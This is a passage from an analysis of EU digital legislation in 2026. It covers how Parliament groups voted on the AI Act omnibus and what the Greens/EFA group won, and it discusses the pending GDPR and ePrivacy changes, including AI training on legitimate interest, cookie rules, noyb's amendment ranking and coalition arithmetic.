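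National differences may also have played a part. Four of the group's seven opponents in March were French. In June, 57 of the 73 French members who took part in the vote abstained. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that abstention was common in the French delegations of both Renew and the Socialists.

In June, 135 of the 174 abstentions came from three groups on the right, the Patriots for Europe, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Europe of Sovereign Nations. None of their members had voted against Parliament's position in March. Piotr Müller of the ECR said his group would abstain because the deal did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots also tried to have Parliament reject the deal, but lost by 468 votes to 135.

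The deal would still have passed, by 388 votes to 101, if all 46 voting members of the Greens/EFA group had opposed it and no other votes had changed.

### The objections and the adopted text

The group secured more on registration and training than on timing. Its objection to the product rules dates from March 2026, while the others in this table come from its November letter:

| The group's objection | Adopted text | Did it get its way? |
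|---|---|---|
| Delay of the high-risk duties | Duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | No |
| End of registration for providers that consider themselves exempt | Registration stays, with less information | Mostly |
| End of companies' AI literacy duty | A weaker duty stays | Partly |
| Weaker fundamental rights impact assessments | The duty stays, with less duplicate paperwork | Yes, though the published proposal had already kept it |
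| Exemption of regulated products | Machinery leaves the main regime; eleven other product laws stay | Partly |

The new dates are the latest ones the Commission had proposed. Parliament and the Council dropped the Commission's mechanism for an earlier start, which made the longest delay certain. But the change also addressed one of the group's objections, because companies could no longer gain time by slowing down work on standards.

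Legislators rejected the Commission's plan to end the registration duty, which is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" according to the recitals. A provider that considers its system exempt must still enter it in the EU database and state which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the member states where the system is available. Outsiders can therefore still find the system, but they have less information to judge whether the exemption is justified. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

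Companies also kept their AI literacy duty. Under the new Article 4, providers and deployers must "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A company that provides a suitable course would probably comply even if its employees learned little from it.

Some deployers of high-risk AI systems must still assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, but they can now reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment they carry out under the GDPR. The AI Office will also provide a template.

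The regulation gives the AI Office more power, but not the independence the group wanted for its proposed Digital Enforcement Agency. The office takes on much of the supervision the Commission had proposed for it and can inspect business premises and impose fines. National authorities keep control of several sensitive areas, such as AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

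### What the delay means for a hiring system

The delay covers AI used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applications would have had to meet the original AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. It must now meet them from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later.

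The effects can last longer than that, because if the company first sells the software in March 2027, it can keep selling the same version after December 2027 under the exemption for systems already on the market. If the company substantially redesigns the software in June 2028, the duties apply from then on.

A competitor that launches a similar product in January 2028 must comply from the start. Two people applying for similar jobs that year could therefore have different protections under the AI Act, depending on which software the employers use. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law would apply in both cases. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities is unchanged.

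### Whether deregulation stayed "to a minimum"

After the final vote, van Sparrentak said in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* that the outcome was a "Green win" and that the group had kept deregulation "to a minimum". But in Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), Amnesty, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and five other organisations had called on Parliament and the Council to reject the same deal.

The group's case is strongest when the law is compared with the Commission's proposal. Registration and a literacy duty survived, and the law gained a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Parliament also insisted that companies could use sensitive data to correct bias only when "strictly necessary". The abstentions on the right also support the group's account, because those members thought the deal did not loosen the rules enough.

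Rejecting the deal might also have led to a looser law. Together, the EPP and the three groups to its right held 377 of Parliament's 718 occupied seats, enough to pass a text without the Greens/EFA group, the S&D or Renew. They would still have needed the Council's agreement.

The organisations compared the deal with the AI Act as adopted in 2024, and on that basis the delay and the longer period for selling exempt systems are clear losses. They also warned that the deal "emboldens industry lobbying" and makes it normal to reopen fundamental rights protections through omnibus laws. The Greens/EFA group had itself said the day before the vote there was no need to reopen the Act.

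The changes to registration can fairly be described as kept "to a minimum", but the delay was as long as the Commission's proposal allowed. Rejecting the deal would have kept the original start date, though companies would have had to comply without finished standards. It would also have removed the nudifier ban from the only bill close to adoption. The Commission was already reviewing the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and could have proposed the ban separately, but a new law would probably not have been ready by December 2026.

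## The GDPR changes still before Parliament

The data omnibus had no deadline like the one that sped up the AI omnibus. If the negotiations fail, the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules continue to apply, so opponents lose nothing by waiting. The proposal is also much larger. Its full title, as given in MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker*, lists eleven laws, seven to amend and four to repeal, whereas the AI omnibus amended only two.

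National governments agreed on a position on the data omnibus on 21 October 2026, after eleven months, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They had settled their position on the AI omnibus in less than four months. Parliament still had no position on the data omnibus in early December.

### The rapporteurs and their draft

The rapporteurs are Marina Kaljurand (S&D, Estonia) for the civil liberties committee (LIBE) and Aura Salla (EPP, Finland) for the industry committee (ITRE).

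Salla's appointment was controversial because she had been a lobbyist for Meta. Two weeks after the appointment became known, Transparency International EU and other watchdog organisations asked the ITRE coordinators to withdraw it, citing her "history of lobbying against EU digital rules" (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*), but she kept the post.

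Kaljurand doubted parts of the proposal from early on. In a LIBE debate covered by heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*, she asked why AI companies should get special permission to use sensitive data and whether processing in AI models was automatically safer than in other applications.

Her committee's first draft would likewise delete several of the proposed GDPR changes and strengthen the protection of electronic communications and users' devices, as Tar (2026) reported on 12 June in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The two rapporteurs then negotiated a joint draft, published on 25 June. It largely kept LIBE's safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It also contained new rules on data intermediaries, a subject on which the Greens/EFA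 group had criticised the Commission.

For the group, this was a much better starting point than the Commission's text. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported that Kaljurand also said on 1 July that the reform should not change the definition of personal data. But a draft report is not binding until the committees vote on it, and members of Parliament later tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules alone.

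### The Council's position on personal data

The Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments had opposed the Commission's proposed change since February. The EU's data protection authorities opposed it too. European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

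This meets the group's main objection to the GDPR amendments. A data broker could not cite a new sentence in the GDPR to argue that the regulation does not cover a device ID. However, the judgments the Commission had relied on would stand, so a broker could still make the same argument in court.

The Council also added rules on pseudonymisation. The EDPB would give technical and legal guidance so that authorities across the EU interpret pseudonymisation and anonymisation in the same way. The Commission had wanted to set the criteria itself. The Council's choice gives independent authorities more influence, but the practical effect will depend on guidance that the board has yet to write. Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for netzpolitik.org, that the definition is unchanged only on the surface and that the new rules are a way to make AI training easier.

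### AI training without consent

On AI training, the Council stayed close to the Commission. A new Article 88 bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). They would not need consent or have to pseudonymise the data first, but people would have a right to object.

A company training an AI model might collect posts from an old internet forum, including one in which a woman describes her divorce under her real name. The company would have to weigh its interest in the data against her interests, but it would not have to ask her permission. She could object if she knew the company had the post. If she found out only after the training, it would be too late to keep the post out of the model, and removing its influence would be difficult.

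The Council would also allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. Gregorová's November objection about weak safeguards therefore still largely applies. The right to object does protect people, but they must exercise it themselves, and they often do not know that a company is using their data.

Campaigners go further, calling the provision a "Pauschalerlaubnis", or blanket permission (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). In *KI*, noyb accused the Irish government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, of putting AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights. The term "blanket permission" overstates what the Council agreed, because a company relying on legitimate interest must still balance its interests against those of the people concerned.

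The change may also matter less in practice than either side suggests. Cornelißen points out that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest already, although the legal position has been disputed. Article 88 bis would mainly make it harder to challenge this reliance on principle, so disputes would be about whether a particular company had balanced the interests properly.

### Cookies and the browser signal

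The Council rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their tracking choices once, for example in a browser. The Council would keep the existing ePrivacy rules and exempt more purposes from the consent requirement. The exemptions would cover cookies necessary to provide a service, measure a website's audience or keep a device secure.

After a user accepts or refuses cookies, a website could not ask again for four months. The Commission had proposed at least six months for refusals. Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions that would let websites ask sooner.

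The group had feared that companies would be able to track people without asking them. The Council's position addresses most of that objection by keeping consent as the general rule, but not all of it, because the list of exceptions is longer. Rudl expects that some cookie banners would disappear but tracking would become somewhat easier. Much depends on how narrowly the final law defines the exception for audience measurement.

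People would also lose the browser signal, which EDRi had called the package's only positive element in November 2025. Germany and France had opposed the signal, warning of harm to the European economy. Without it, people would still have to answer a banner on each new website that wants to track them.

### The vote among governments

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Blocking it would have taken four states with 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 21%.

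Their votes do not make them allies of the Greens/EFA group. Germany wanted looser rules than its partners on repeat cookie requests, though it shared one complaint with the group. According to government sources that Rudl cites, Germany would have liked the Commission to carry out an impact assessment first.

### How noyb graded the amendments

On 12 October 2026, noyb published a grading of the amendments that members of Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules. Its staff judged whether each one would strengthen or weaken privacy. A group's score is the number that strengthen it minus the number that weaken it. The figures below come from GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the website noyb created for the results, and the last column is calculated from them:

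| Group | Strengthen privacy | Weaken privacy | Score | Share that strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 25 | 8 | +17 | 76% |
| S&D | 37 | 25 | +12 | 60% |
| The Left | 24 | 12 | +12 | 67% |
| Renew | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Patriots for Europe | 24 | 49 | -25 | 33% |
| ECR | 25 | 89 | -64 | 22% |
| EPP | 24 | 248 | -224 | 9% |

noyb gives the Greens/EFA group the highest score, but noyb is a party to the dispute. It has campaigned against the data omnibus since the Commission published it, and it promises in its announcement, *Ranking*, to show who fights for privacy "and who for Big Tech". A company lawyer might grade some of the same amendments as harmless clarifications.

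The scores also depend on how many amendments a group tabled, and the EPP's is so low partly because it tabled so many. The percentages remove that effect, and the order hardly changes, except that The Left moves ahead of the S&D. Neither measure weights amendments by importance, so one that restores the old definition of personal data counts as much as one that adjusts a reporting deadline.

Even the Greens/EFA group tabled eight amendments that noyb thought would weaken privacy. According to noyb, almost every member who tabled amendments proposed some that would strengthen privacy and some that would weaken it. Members of Renew, which scored zero overall, differed particularly widely, and five of the ten members who pushed back most against the Commission's proposals belong to Renew.

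The results for individual members are harder to interpret. Five Patriots members have identical figures, probably because they signed the same amendments. Salla, the ITRE rapporteur, scored -35, even though the draft she wrote with Kaljurand kept most of LIBE's safeguards. Her amendments suggest that she accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation rather than as the result she wanted.

### The case for the changes

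Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the Council's position would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" without giving up established policy goals. Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, said the position would make it easier for businesses to operate across Europe while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

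The argument is strongest on AI training, because a developer working in several member states needs to know whether it can use legitimate interest at all, and an explicit rule would make the answer the same everywhere. It is weaker on incident reporting, because governments preferred national portals to the single EU portal the Commission had proposed for reporting cyberattacks and data breaches. A company operating in several countries would gain less from national portals, although the Council does want common rules for cross-border incidents.

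The EPP also presents the package as simplification. Speakers at a hearing organised by the EPP Group included representatives of the online retailer Zalando, the medical device maker Medtronic and Siemens Energy. Oliver Schenk, the group's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, gave the closing remarks. Axel Voss, one of the EPP's most experienced members on data protection, has been more cautious. In the LIBE debate he said it was still unclear whether the Commission's draft would bring legal certainty, and he urged Parliament not to let itself be rushed. He may still want looser rules, as he has the lowest score of any member in noyb's ranking, at -67.

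Some supporters of reform think the Council has conceded too much. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) argued in June that the Council was cutting the law's articles, lengthening its recitals and giving more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. The EDPB's role in pseudonymisation is one example. The Greens/EFA group sees that role as an advantage because it trusts the independent authorities more than the Commission.

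Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, also doubted that the changes would simplify anything, but for a different reason. White reports that she thought the Commission's original provisions on AI training would "create more issues than they simplify". Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July, industry was complaining that deregulation was too slow, while digital rights groups were complaining that it went too far.

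### Where a majority could come from

Parliament adopts its first position by a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. If all 720 members voted for or against, a majority would be 361. Based on the seats each group held in July 2024, the main combinations are:

| Combination | Seats | Compared with 361 |
|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA, S&D and The Left | 235 | 126 short |
| Greens/EFA, S&D, The Left and Renew | 312 | 49 short |
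| Greens/EFA, S&D and EPP | 377 | 16 more |
| EPP, S&D and Renew | 401 | 40 more |
| EPP, ECR, Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations | 375 | 14 more |

Even if all 33 members who belonged to no group voted with the Greens/EFA group, its usual allies and Renew, they would have only 345 votes. To reach a majority, they would need support from the EPP or groups further to the right. The EPP can reach one without the Greens/EFA group.

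The four groups could close the gap of 49 votes if about a quarter of the EPP's 188 members voted with them, or if enough opponents abstained. If 97 of the other 408 members abstained and the rest voted against, the four groups would win by 312 to 311. Many members on the right abstained in the final vote on the AI omnibus, but they wanted more deregulation and would have little reason to help a stricter text pass.

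Renew's votes are not certain either. The group opposed the new definition of personal data in November 2025, so it is a likely partner on that point, but its score of zero in noyb's ranking suggests it would be less reliable on the GDPR as a whole. The Greens/EFA group is therefore more likely to win votes on single amendments than on the entire text.

The S&D and Renew suspended coalition talks with the EPP in November 2026 after it again sided with the far right, Euronews reported on 25 November (*S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP*, 2026). If the breach lasts, the EPP will have more reason to seek votes for the data omnibus from parties to its right, the outcome the Greens/EFA group can do least about.

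### The timetable

The internal market committee (IMCO), which only gives an opinion on this file, was scheduled to vote on 10 November, according to MediaLaws. In October, Rudl expected Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Trilogues with the Council can start only after that.

On 19 November, a year after the proposal, a broad coalition of organisations urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights in the name of simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH). Nordic business organisations, by contrast, proposed seven amendments to take the simplification further.

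The February date now looks doubtful. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 7 December that Parliament's negotiations have paused because of divisions within the EPP. The confederation wants faster reform and regards the pause as a setback. For the Greens/EFA group, the pause is the most promising development in months, because any majority it could join for a stricter text needs EPP votes.
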